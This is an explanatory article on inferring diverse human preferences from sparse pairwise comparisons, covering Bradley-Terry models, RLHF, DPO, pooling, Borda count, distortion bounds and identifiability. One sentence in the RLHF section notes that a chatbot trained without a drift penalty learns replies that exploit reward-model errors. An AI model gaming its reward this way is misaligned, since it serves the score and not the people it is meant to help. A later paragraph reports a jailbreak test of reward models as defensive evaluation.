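# Learning diverse human preferences from pairwise comparisons when each person answers few questions

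## Comparisons, preference models and pooling

In a pairwise comparison, a person says which of two options they prefer. Psychologists, economists and pollsters have collected such answers for about a century, partly because most people find it easier to choose between two things than to score each one. AI developers now collect them on a large scale to train chatbots to give the kinds of replies people like. The people who answer usually want different things, and each tends to answer only one or a few questions. The statistical problem is to infer how preferences vary across a population from so few answers per person.

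Suppose a company asks 10,000 people whether they prefer short or detailed replies from a chatbot, and asks a different 10,000 whether they prefer a warm or neutral tone. Both questions split evenly, but the company still doesn't know whether the people who want short replies are also the ones who want a neutral tone. If they are, two versions of the chatbot would suit everyone. If the two preferences are unrelated, it would take four. Could the company find out by asking a million more people? To answer that, we start with how a person's preferences turn into choices.

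### Models of a single choice

Most models begin with utility, a number for how much a person values an option. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person picks option A over option B depends on the gap between the two utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0, the person picks A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises that to 88%, and a gap of zero lowers it to 50%. Utilities of 11 and 10 give the same 73% as 1 and 0, so choices carry information only about differences in utility, not its level. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the statistics of the field.

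The randomness in the formula stands for whatever makes one person answer the same question differently on different days. Lasting differences between people, which this randomness does not include, are called heterogeneity. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because the two can look the same in the data.

The formula also implies that odds multiply across linked comparisons. If someone prefers A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists this rule among more than twenty separate arguments that lead to the same formula. Ernst Zermelo proposed the formula in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Louis Thurstone's 1927 work led to a similar model that uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one,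 and the two usually fit data about equally well.

A model can give each of fifty chatbots its own utility, but a chatbot can write too many possible replies for this to work for replies. The linear utility model instead gives each option a list of features and each person a list of weights. A person's utility for an option is the sum of each weight times the matching feature. Suppose reply A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, while reply B scores 1 and 2. Someone with weights 1 and 0.5 values A at 3.5 and B at 2, and under Bradley-Terry picks A 82% of the time. Someone who dislikes detail, with weights −0.5 and 1, values A at −0.5 and B at 1.5, and picks A 12% of the time. The preference distribution is then the distribution of these weights across the population.

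Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study this model with features taken from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. In the main version, people always pick the option with the higher utility. Multiplying all of a person's weights by ten then changes none of their answers, so Ge and colleagues fix the length of every weight vector at one. Under Bradley-Terry the length matters, because a longer weight vector widens the differences in utility between options and makes the person's choices more consistent.

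Linear weights imply that if a bit more detail is good, a lot more is better. The ideal point model, which Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, avoids that assumption by placing people and options in the same space, where a person prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal. Someone whose ideal reply is 200 words long prefers a 100-word reply to a 400-word one, because the first is 100 words off and the second is 200 off. The midpoint between the two replies is 250 words, and everyone with an ideal below 250 gives the same answer. One comparison therefore shows which side of the midpoint a person's ideal is on, but not where on that side. With several features, the midpoint becomes a flat surface midway between the two options. *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Tatli, Chen and Vinayak, 2024) describes a population by the share of people whose ideals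 fall in each region formed by these surfaces.

### How comparisons train AI models, and how few each person gives

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. The developer fits a reward model, a function that scores any reply, by finding the scores that make the raters' choices most likely under the Bradley-Terry formula. With linear utilities, this amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' features, as Liu and colleagues point out. The developer then trains the chatbot to write higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to learn to write replies that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It replaces the reward with a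 measure of how much more likely the chatbot is than the starting model to write a given reply, which lets the developer fit the chatbot to the comparisons in one step. The standard forms of both methods assume that everyone has the same utilities.

The amount each person contributes varies widely. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, anyone can type a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, a tie, or both bad. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers in a later public log that runs to August 2024, an average of about 3.7 per identifier.

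The typical voter casts even fewer votes than that average. On the pairs of unchanging models that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, and the rest averaged about two and a half each. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one person with a phone and an office computer may count as two people, and a whole office may count as one. Arena has since passed 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors, according to *$100M in eight months*, an announcement by its chief executive, Angelopoulos. Votes per person can't be calculated from those totals, because the votes accumulated over years and the visitors are counted monthly.

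By contrast, Anthropic's early dataset of helpful and harmless replies has 338,704 conversations from 143 people, nearly 2,400 each, by Chiang and colleagues' count. Researchers can learn a lot about those 143 people from records that long, but rather little about anybody else. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically collect such datasets without keeping the raters' identifiers. One person's comparisons then can't be linked, so the data look as if each person had answered only once.

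### Separate models, one model, and partial pooling

When each person answers few questions, an analyst has to decide how much to use other people's answers in estimating that person's preferences. Fitting a separate model to each person (no pooling) preserves every difference between people, but each person gives far too few answers for reliable estimates. If someone compares A with B once and chooses A, A's win rate is 100%, and the Bradley-Terry utility gap that best fits that rate is infinite. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, run into this problem when they estimate utilities user by user, and have to replace the infinite values with finite ones before averaging.

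Features help, but a person may still answer too few questions to fit a separate model for them. The feature vector from LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, has 4,096 entries, so fitting a linear model to a single Arena voter would mean estimating that many weights from three or four answers. Tatli and colleagues cite a result that, in the ideal point model, locating one person's ideal point to within a distance ε in d dimensions takes on the order of d log(d/ε) comparisons. For ten dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, that is tens of questions per person, up to a constant factor.

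Complete pooling, at the other extreme, fits one model to everyone. It makes the most of scarce answers, and Chiang and colleagues use it to build the Arena leaderboard, estimating a single Bradley-Terry score for each chatbot from all the votes together. But the fitted model may not represent anyone. If half of a population prefers short replies by a utility gap of 2 and the other half prefers detailed replies by the same amount, the pooled gap is zero, as if everyone were indifferent. A pooled model may also rank the options in a different order from their average utility.

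Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. Each person has their own parameters, which the analyst assumes follow some distribution across the population. The analyst estimates that distribution from everyone's answers together. The estimate for someone who has answered only two questions is close to the population average, and it moves toward what their own answers suggest as they answer more.

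Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, shows the effect using measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses across 85 Minnesota counties, with counties in place of people and houses in place of answers. With no pooling, the estimate for Lac Qui Parle County, which had two houses in the survey, was implausibly high. Complete pooling gave every county the same estimate, so it could not identify the dangerous ones. When Gelman left out single houses and predicted their radon levels on a logarithmic scale, the root-mean-square error was 0.86 with no pooling, 0.84 with complete pooling and 0.79 with partial pooling. When he left out whole counties, the error was 0.50 with complete pooling and 0.40 with partial pooling, which could use soil uranium as a predictor.

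Those gains are modest but useful. Each house supplied a measurement on a continuous scale, which carries more information than a choice between two options, so estimates from comparisons depend more on the assumed distribution. If an analyst assumes a bell curve and the population consists of two opposed camps, the estimates pull members of both camps towards a middle position that nobody holds. A mixture model, which divides people into a fixed number of types, would suit the camps better, but it requires an assumption about how many types there are. Partial pooling is also of little use unless the data record which answers came from the same person.

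### Identifiability and sample size

Collecting more answers solves only some of these problems. It can make sampling error as small as we like. Suppose that, across a whole population, a share p of choices on some question would go to A. If we ask m people drawn at random, once each, the share who choose A estimates p with variance p(1 − p)/m, a formula that *Judging with Confidence* (2025) derives for people judging pairs of options. With p at 0.6, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for 100 people and half a point for 10,000.

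A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind at hand would determine it uniquely. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, places this question before any estimation and asks whether someone who knew the entire population behind the data would also know the quantity. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term into the literature in 1949 to separate this problem from the problem of small samples. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that more data of the same kind cannot fix a failure of identification. Only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can help.

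The 60% above could describe different populations. Perhaps 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, or perhaps each person chooses A six times out of ten. *Judging with Confidence* defines the population's preference as the average of the individual probabilities, which is 0.6 in both cases. With one answer from each of ten thousand people, we could estimate that average precisely but couldn't distinguish the two populations.

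Some failures of identification are harmless. In the Bradley-Terry model, choices depend only on differences in utility, so nobody can learn the overall level of utility from them. Chiang and colleagues therefore set one chatbot's score to zero, which doesn't change any predicted choice.

The company with two questions, by contrast, cannot tell how the two preferences combine in its population. The population might consist of two equal camps, one that wants short, neutral replies and one that wants detailed, warm ones, or of four equal groups, one for each combination. In both cases, half of the first sample picks short and half of the second picks warm. Any share from 0 to 50% of people who want replies both short and neutral fits these results perfectly, and asking a million more people one question each would only make the two 50% estimates more precise.

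The company could use either of Manski's remedies. It could assume that taste in length and taste in tone are unrelated, which implies that 25% of people want short, warm replies, but that figure depends entirely on the assumption. Or it could ask the same people both questions and keep each person's two answers together. If people answer consistently, a few hundred of them would be plenty to tell the two populations apart, because nobody asks for short, warm replies if there are two camps, whereas a quarter of people do if there are four groups.

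## What one model fitted to everyone recovers

Pooled answers can mislead even about a single pair of options. Suppose 80% of a population prefer reply A to reply B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 20% prefer B by 5 units. Average utility favours B by 0.2, because 0.2 × 5 is 1 and 0.8 × 1 is only 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people in the majority pick A 73.1% of the time and people in the minority pick it 0.7% of the time. Across the whole population, A wins 58.6% of comparisons:

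0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.007 = 0.586

A single Bradley-Terry model reproduces that share with a utility gap of 0.35 in favour of A. A developer who trains a chatbot on this model will steer it towards the reply with the lower average utility. More comparisons won't help, because the model already fits the win rate exactly.

### Why average utility goes missing

A person's gap is their utility for A minus their utility for B, and σ is the logistic function. From the comparisons, the developer learns the average of σ(gap) over people. Complete pooling treats this number as σ(average gap), but the two usually differ because σ is nonlinear. Here the average of σ(gap) is 58.6%, while the average gap is −0.2 and σ(−0.2) is 45%.

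The curve flattens at both ends, so making a strong preference stronger barely changes the answers. Someone who prefers B by 5 already picks it 99.3% of the time. If the minority's gap grew from 5 to 50, B's lead in average utility would grow from 0.2 to 9.2, but A's win rate would only fall from 58.6% to 58.5%. But the curve is almost straight near zero, so if we divide both groups' gaps by ten, A wins 49.5% of comparisons and the pooled model correctly puts B ahead by about 0.02.

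Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, approximate the error with a Taylor expansion:

average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap

The variance in the 80/20 population is 5.76, and the extra term raises the predicted win rate from 45% to 52%. That is correctly above 50% but well short of 58.6%, because the expansion is accurate only for moderate gaps. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kind of estimator, which minimises an average loss over the data, cannot recover the variance from anonymous data, though a second answer from the same person makes it possible.

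The deeper problem is that one anonymous answer per person can't identify which option has the higher average utility. The 80/20 population and a population in which everybody prefers A by 0.35 both give A a 58.6% win rate, but average utility favours B in the first and A in the second. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people always pick the option they value more, any method a developer uses will, for some population, rank options differently from their average utility. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with utility, as they do in Bradley-Terry, even with only two options and two types of people.

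One reason to aim for average utility is that its ranking of replies stays the same when a constant is added to every utility of one type of person. Such a shift changes none of their choices, but it can change which reply is best for the worst-off type. Shirali and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' utilities give rankings with this property, and equal weight per person is the natural choice. However, the average assumes that a unit of utility counts the same for everyone. In the Bradley-Terry model, a unit reflects how consistently someone chooses, and people can be very consistent about things that hardly matter to them, so a gap of 5 may overstate what the minority stands to lose.

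### Borda count

With two options, the pooled model ranks first whichever one people choose more often. With more options, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks them by Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average win rate against the field:

Borda count of a = average over options b of P(a random person picks a over b)

This holds when developers compare all pairs equally often, have unlimited data and give each option its own score. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. If an option wins more often on average than the model predicts, raising its score improves the fit, so at the best fit every option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Because each option is compared equally often with every other, a higher score always means a higher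 predicted win rate, and the scores must rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts. Zermelo had already found that predicted and actual win rates are equal, but he assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the data, which the survey's proof doesn't require.

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat differences between raters as one case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model. When each person always picks the option they value more, an option's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. People rank their favourite reply first whether they love it or barely prefer it to the next, so the Borda count doesn't reflect how strongly they prefer it. In their example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. Those users slightly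 prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The pooled model learns to leave the grants out, even though a minority needs the information badly.

Borda count can also favour a reply that nobody values highly. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of people judging summaries. One type values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, another at 4, 1 and 0, and the last at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other two lengths, so a pooled model ranks them first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be partly why some chatbots seem like a "safe average", an effect people usually attribute to safety training.

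The ranking also depends on which options the developer compares. Suppose two types of people are equally common. One values three replies at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second reply has the highest average utility. If the third reply makes up 2% of the opponents that replies are compared against, and the other two split the rest evenly, the pooled model correctly ranks the second reply first. If the third reply's share rises to 4%, the model ranks the first reply above the second, although nobody's preferences have changed.

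Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, using utilities they estimated for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top answer in 136. In half of the affected questions, moving 23% of the probability from some options to others was enough. The comparisons were simulated and the groups were broad, so these figures are better evidence of how fragile Borda rankings can be than of how often real reward models go wrong.

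Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each option, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition fails if one option divides people much more than the others do. They also construct a case in which most people pick the option with higher average utility in every pair, but the pooled model still ranks some options in the wrong order.

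### When one Bradley-Terry model fits a mixed population

Whoever the raters are, anonymous comparisons encode one probability for each pair of replies to a prompt: how often one is chosen over the other. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from these probabilities and ask when a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce them. It can do so exactly when each reply has a positive number h such that, for every pair the raters compare,

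(times y beats z) / (times z beats y) = h(y) / h(z)

In a Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two options' utilities is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so odds multiply across linked comparisons. Most mixed populations violate this rule. Suppose half the people prefer A to B by 2 units of utility and B to C by 2, while the other half are indifferent among all three. Across the whole population, A beats B at odds of 2.23 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds. Under a Bradley-Terry model, A would then beat C at odds of 4.97 to 1, or 83% of the time, but A actually wins 74% of the time.

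A good fit doesn't show that people agree, because the pooled model can also fit some mixed populations. With only two options, it can fit any win rate strictly between 0 and 100%. With more options, it exactly fits a population of perfectly consistent people if their utilities vary around shared averages by independent amounts from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. It then recovers the order of the averages. It also fits two equal camps with exactly opposite tastes, like the earlier camps that disagreed about the length of replies.

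Pukdee and colleagues also describe the condition in terms of how developers build a dataset. A Bradley-Terry model automatically fits if, for each prompt, the winning and losing replies come independently from two separate sources. If a developer makes winning replies by editing losing ones, the two are not independent, and the model may not fit.

When no Bradley-Terry model fits, training finds the closest one by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, giving more weight to pairs that raters compare more often. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points when a Bradley-Terry model could fit the data and 6.6 points when it couldn't. More data reduced both errors, but the error can shrink to zero only when a Bradley-Terry model can fit the data.

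### Learning a range of utilities for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. One version fits a mean and a variance to each reply, and another spreads probability over a grid of utility values. Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed choices, assuming that a reply is chosen when a utility drawn from its distribution exceeds one drawn independently from the other reply's. A wide distribution indicates that a reply's value may depend on information the model doesn't have.

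One test of the idea used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, where half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. The model's input didn't show which was which. The measure was r², the share of variation in utility that the replies explain. In the mean-and-variance version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data but fell to 0.53 for the two combined, so the method did detect the hidden conflict.

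It also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary pooled model scored the harmful reply above a safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. Scoring each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution in the grid version reduced this to 13.4%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons from 68.2% to 66.2%. The gain came from this cautious scoring, since the distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one when scored by their averages.

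The impossibility result still applies to this method. In the mean-and-variance version, a reply that wins more than half of its comparisons against another has the higher mean, so A would still have the higher mean in the 80/20 population. Because the draws are independent, the method also can't learn whether the people who like one reply are the ones who dislike another. The test used two opposing sets of instructions, and that difference is probably easier to detect than differences of taste among thousands of raters.

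### The same problem in direct preference optimization

DPO makes the same substitution, although it has no separate reward model. Suppose a chatbot is trained to strike the best balance between high average utility and staying close to its starting model. For any two replies, this training changes the log of their probability ratio in proportion to their gap in average utility. DPO works backwards, treating the change as a utility gap. It puts that gap through the logistic function and adjusts the chatbot until the result matches the raters' choices.

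That works if everyone has the same utilities. In a mixed population, the choices reflect the average of σ(gap), but DPO fits σ(average gap), so it would push a chatbot towards A in the 80/20 example. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO gives the replies with the highest Borda counts the largest increase in probability relative to the starting model.

They then ask what a developer could do with much richer data, in which one person of every type judges each pair. Suppose a panel of five represents the 80/20 population, with four members who prefer A by 1 and one who prefers B by 5, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all five agree. The odds that a unanimous panel picked B rather than A are the product of the five members' individual odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of their utility gaps. That sum is 5 − 4 = 1 in favour of B, and dividing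 it by five gives 0.2, the difference in average utility.

The method is consistent (it converges on the right answer as data accumulate), but it wastes most of the data because this panel would agree on only about 0.7% of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods like DPO that train the chatbot directly on panel answers. With more than three equally common types under Bradley-Terry, any consistent loss function has to ignore every comparison on which the panel splits. A developer could avoid this by training a reward model for each type and averaging them, but that requires extra training and knowing each rater's type.

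One experiment with Llama 3 8B simulated three types of rater, who liked long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous answers raised the reward model's agreement with true average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the simulated answers to each pair were redrawn until all three types agreed. Real panels would need many more answers to produce as many unanimous labels.

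### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the largest ratio, over all possible populations, between the best average utility any chatbot could achieve and the average utility the training method achieves with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility they could have had.

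They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by a Bradley-Terry model with a shared constant β:

P(x over y) = σ(β × (u(x) − u(y)))

A larger β means people choose more consistently. If someone picks a worthless reply over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The 80/20 population fits this model with β at 5 and a utility gap of 0.2 for the 80% who prefer A and 1 for the 20% who prefer B. If each person's less-liked reply has zero utility for them, A has an average utility of 0.16 and B has 0.20, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.25.

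When each person answers once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6. The proof uses a small minority who value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0, and a majority who slightly prefer every other reply to the special one. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits evenly. A Bradley-Terry model with equal scores then fits perfectly, and nothing in the data indicates which reply is special, yet its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other. If there are many replies, a guess will almost certainly miss it.

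Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It skips the scores and looks for a mix of replies that no other allowed mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Even the mix with the highest average utility can't beat it that often, which limits how much higher that mix's average utility can be. The limit comes from comparing the logistic curve's slope at zero with its average slope between zero and β, so the guarantee is weaker when the curve bends more.

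RLHF and DPO do worse, especially when the developer limits how far the chatbot can move from its starting model. The approximations in the table are for large β.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one answer per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least β, at most of order β² | Grows at least exponentially with β |

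The results for RLHF and DPO assume that the two replies in each comparison are independent draws from the same distribution. If the developer pairs replies in some other way, the distortion of RLHF and DPO under a drift limit can be arbitrarily large. The guarantee for Nash learning holds for any way of pairing replies, as long as every pair comes up sometimes.

The exponential result comes from a population in which most people value reply c at 1, reply a at 1/β and reply b at 0, and a small minority likes only b. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which usually wins. But because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so the pooled model scores b above a. If the starting chatbot almost never writes c and the drift limit keeps c rare, RLHF trains the chatbot to write b instead of a. With β at 4.6, a minority of 3.5% is enough to cause this, and a's average utility is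 then six times b's.

These are worst cases, and the one for RLHF depends on raters comparing replies that the chatbot rarely writes. Gölz and colleagues don't know how large the distortion can get when the compared replies come from the starting chatbot. They analyse one prompt at a time and leave aside errors in generalising to new prompts. They also warn that Chatbot Arena's pooled rankings may be sensitive to the site's practice of comparing new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

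### When complete pooling is a good choice

Much of this damage occurs only when people disagree strongly. If people's utility gaps are small, the logistic curve is close to a straight line and the pooled model comes close to average utility. Large gaps also do little harm if people share a favourite reply. For Nash-style training, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, bound the loss using how far the best single policy falls short of giving each person their own favourite reply. With β at 4.6 and unlimited data, the average utility lost is at most 1.34 times that shortfall. If everyone has the same favourite and the chatbot is free to give it, the loss is zero, however much people disagree about the other replies.

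Another experiment used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. A single Nash-trained policy for everyone had a distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. Training one policy that could respond to known group membership reduced that to 1.08. Pooling everyone therefore caused some loss, but much less than the theoretical worst case.

A pooled model of ten chatbots also has only nine free scores to estimate, however many people vote, and it can be fitted without recording who gave which answer. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. For such tasks, splitting the data by person would mostly add noise.

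Even where people disagree, average utility may not be what a developer wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count limits their influence. Borda count also favours compromise. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B has the higher Borda count because it always beats C, which brings its average win rate to 70%. Nobody ranks B last, so it is arguably the better choice for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same reply.

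A developer who would rather follow the majority can still use one pooled model. If several people judge each pair, the developer can replace their answers with the majority's answer before fitting. The scores then rank replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, which puts A first. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already do this, usually because they regard the minority answers as noise. The developer can also change how much each comparison counts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that a suitable reweighting makes the fitted ranking respect both unanimous preferences and pairwise majorities.

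Both the Borda result and the majority-vote version assume that every reply has its own score. Real reward models compute scores from shared features, so one reply's score can't be set independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model of this kind can rank one reply below another even when every rater prefers the first.

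## What one comparison per person reveals about the population

Suppose 70% of one sample prefer A to B, and 60% of a different sample prefer C to D. The share of the population who prefer both A and C can't exceed 60%, because only 60% prefer C. It also can't be below 30%, because groups that make up 70% and 60% of the same population must overlap by at least that much. Any share between those limits fits the answers equally well, however large the samples are.

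Different questions can sometimes narrow a range like this, but some populations look the same whatever the questions are. Suppose half of a population has weights w and the other half has the opposite weights, −w. A pair of options with a utility gap of g for one half then has a gap of −g for the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average chance of choosing the first option is

½σ(g) + ½σ(−g) = ½

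for every pair of options and every w. The answers therefore can't distinguish two strongly opposed camps from a population with no preferences at all.

The company that asked about length and tone has this problem. It might be facing either two camps with opposite preferences or four groups that form two pairs of opposites. If utilities are linear, both populations would split evenly on any comparison of length and tone, not just the two the company tried.

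### Opposite preferences cancel out

Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, work out the general case. In the model, each person makes one choice between two options, using their own weights. One weight is a constant term that absorbs the randomness in the answer, and the vector of weights has length one.

Let f(b) be the density of people with weights b. The answers depend only on f(b) − f(−b), which is how many more people hold b than its opposite, so they can't reveal f(b) + f(−b), the number who hold either. For example, if 5% of people have one set of preferences and 3% have the reverse, one answer from each person can reveal the 2-point difference, but the answers would look the same if the shares were 12% and 10%, with fewer people holding other preferences. The average weights depend only on these differences, which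 is why Ge and colleagues can recover the average from one answer per person.

Gautier and Kitamura show that the whole distribution becomes identifiable under two conditions. First, the questions must cover every possible difference in features, however large. Second, everybody's weights must lie in the same half of the space, so nobody's weights are the exact opposite of anyone else's. Economists can often defend the second condition when price is one of the features, because hardly anyone would rather pay more for the same thing. Under that condition, f(−b) is zero wherever f(b) is not, so the difference between them is just f(b). Similarly, in the 70/60 example, if we knew that nobody prefers both B and D, exactly 30% would have to prefer both A and C.

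The answers can also contradict the second condition. If the positive differences add up to less than the whole population, some people must have opposite weights. For chatbots, accuracy might play the role of price, but accuracy and warmth are harder to vary without limit because a reply can only be so accurate or so warm. Even when both conditions hold, small errors in the choice shares can become large errors in the estimated distribution, so Gautier and Kitamura smooth the estimate, which loses some fine detail.

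### Dividing people into regions

Tatli and colleagues use the ideal point model to study the case where each person answers one question. Each pair of items splits the space of possible ideal points in two, and several pairs divide it into regions. People in the same region would give the same answers to all the questions, so the goal is to estimate the share of people in each region, not where they are within it.

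Let p be the list of these unknown shares, and let q be the list of shares on each side of each cut, which an analyst can estimate by asking random samples. The share on one side of a cut is the sum of the shares of all the regions on that side. In matrix form,

Hp = q

where H has a row for each side of each cut and a column for each region. An entry is 1 if the region is on that side and 0 if it isn't. The regions' shares are identifiable if only one valid p solves this equation, where "valid" means that no share is negative and they all add up to 1.

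If people differ only in how long they like replies to be, there is always exactly one solution. Suppose 30% prefer a 100-word reply to a 200-word one, and 75% prefer a 100-word reply to a 400-word one. The midpoints are 150 and 250 words, so

share below 150 = 30%

share below 250 = 75%

Subtracting gives 45% between 150 and 250 words, which leaves 25% above 250. The same method works for any number of pairs. On a line, |T| different cuts make |T| + 1 intervals. The shares in these intervals must add up to 1, so the |T| measured shares are just enough to determine them.

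The error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people per pair. With 10,000 people per pair, the share in an interval between two cuts has a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points. Tatli and colleagues also give an explicit bound on the total error. Its rate is right, but its constant looks too small, because their proof bounds the error in each share and then applies that bound to the sum of the errors.

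The guarantees assume that people always choose the option closer to their ideal. If 5% of the answers were accidentally reversed, the 30% and 75% would become 32% and 72.5%, and the estimate for the middle interval would be 40.5% instead of 45%, however many people answered.

With a second feature, such as warmth, the cuts can cross. Two crossing cuts make four regions, but we measure only two shares, which give three equations when we include the total. If we take 10% of the population out of each of two opposite regions and add 10% to each of the other two, every side of each cut gains as many people as it loses, so the measured shares don't change.

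Tatli and colleagues prove that H always has rank |T| + 1, so the answers supply |T| + 1 independent equations. In d dimensions, however, the number of regions can grow in proportion to |T|^d.

| Pairs compared | Independent equations | Most regions with two features | Most regions with three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 176 |

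Comparing more pairs therefore makes the problem worse in one sense, because each new pair adds one equation but can add many new regions. The exception is when all the cuts are parallel, which reduces the problem to the case of a line.

### Why it doesn't help to assume that most regions are empty

In other fields, researchers often solve a system with too few equations by assuming that most of the unknowns are zero. Here, that would mean assuming that people cluster in a few regions. By a standard theorem, every solution with at most k non-zero entries is unique among such solutions only if any 2k columns of the matrix are linearly independent. But the columns for the four regions around a crossing are never independent, because the columns for one opposite pair have the same sum as the columns for the other pair. This is why people could move between the pairs without changing any answers.

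The assumption therefore fails as soon as two regions contain people. The company's population might split into a camp that wants short, neutral replies and a camp that wants detailed, warm ones. Or one camp might want short, warm replies and the other detailed, neutral ones. Each population occupies only two of the four regions, and both fit the answers perfectly. The best general guarantee Tatli and colleagues could find for matrices like H covers only populations in which everyone is in the same region.

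A good fit with few regions isn't evidence that the others are empty, either. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that some population occupying at most |T| + 1 regions matches the answers exactly. Even if people were spread over all 56 regions made by ten cuts, a population in 11 of them would fit just as well. *Sparse Choice Models* (2010) addresses the same problem for distributions over rankings by choosing the one that uses the fewest rankings. It justifies this choice by simplicity and acknowledges that the data don't determine the distribution.

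Tatli and colleagues find a condition that guarantees a unique solution. Each column of H is a point whose coordinates are the answers that people in one region would give. The population's answers, q, are a weighted average of these points, so q lies in the solid shape that has them as its corners. The solution is unique if q is inside a simplicial face of that shape, which is a face that is a point, a line segment, a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Each position in such a face corresponds to only one set of weights on the corners.

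With two crossing cuts, the shape is a square. Its centre is the midpoint of both diagonals, which correspond to the company's two possible pairs of camps. In the 70/60 example, q is also inside the square, so many combinations of the corners produce it. But if everyone preferred A to B and 60% still preferred C to D, q would be on an edge, and we would know that 60% prefer A and C and 40% prefer A and D.

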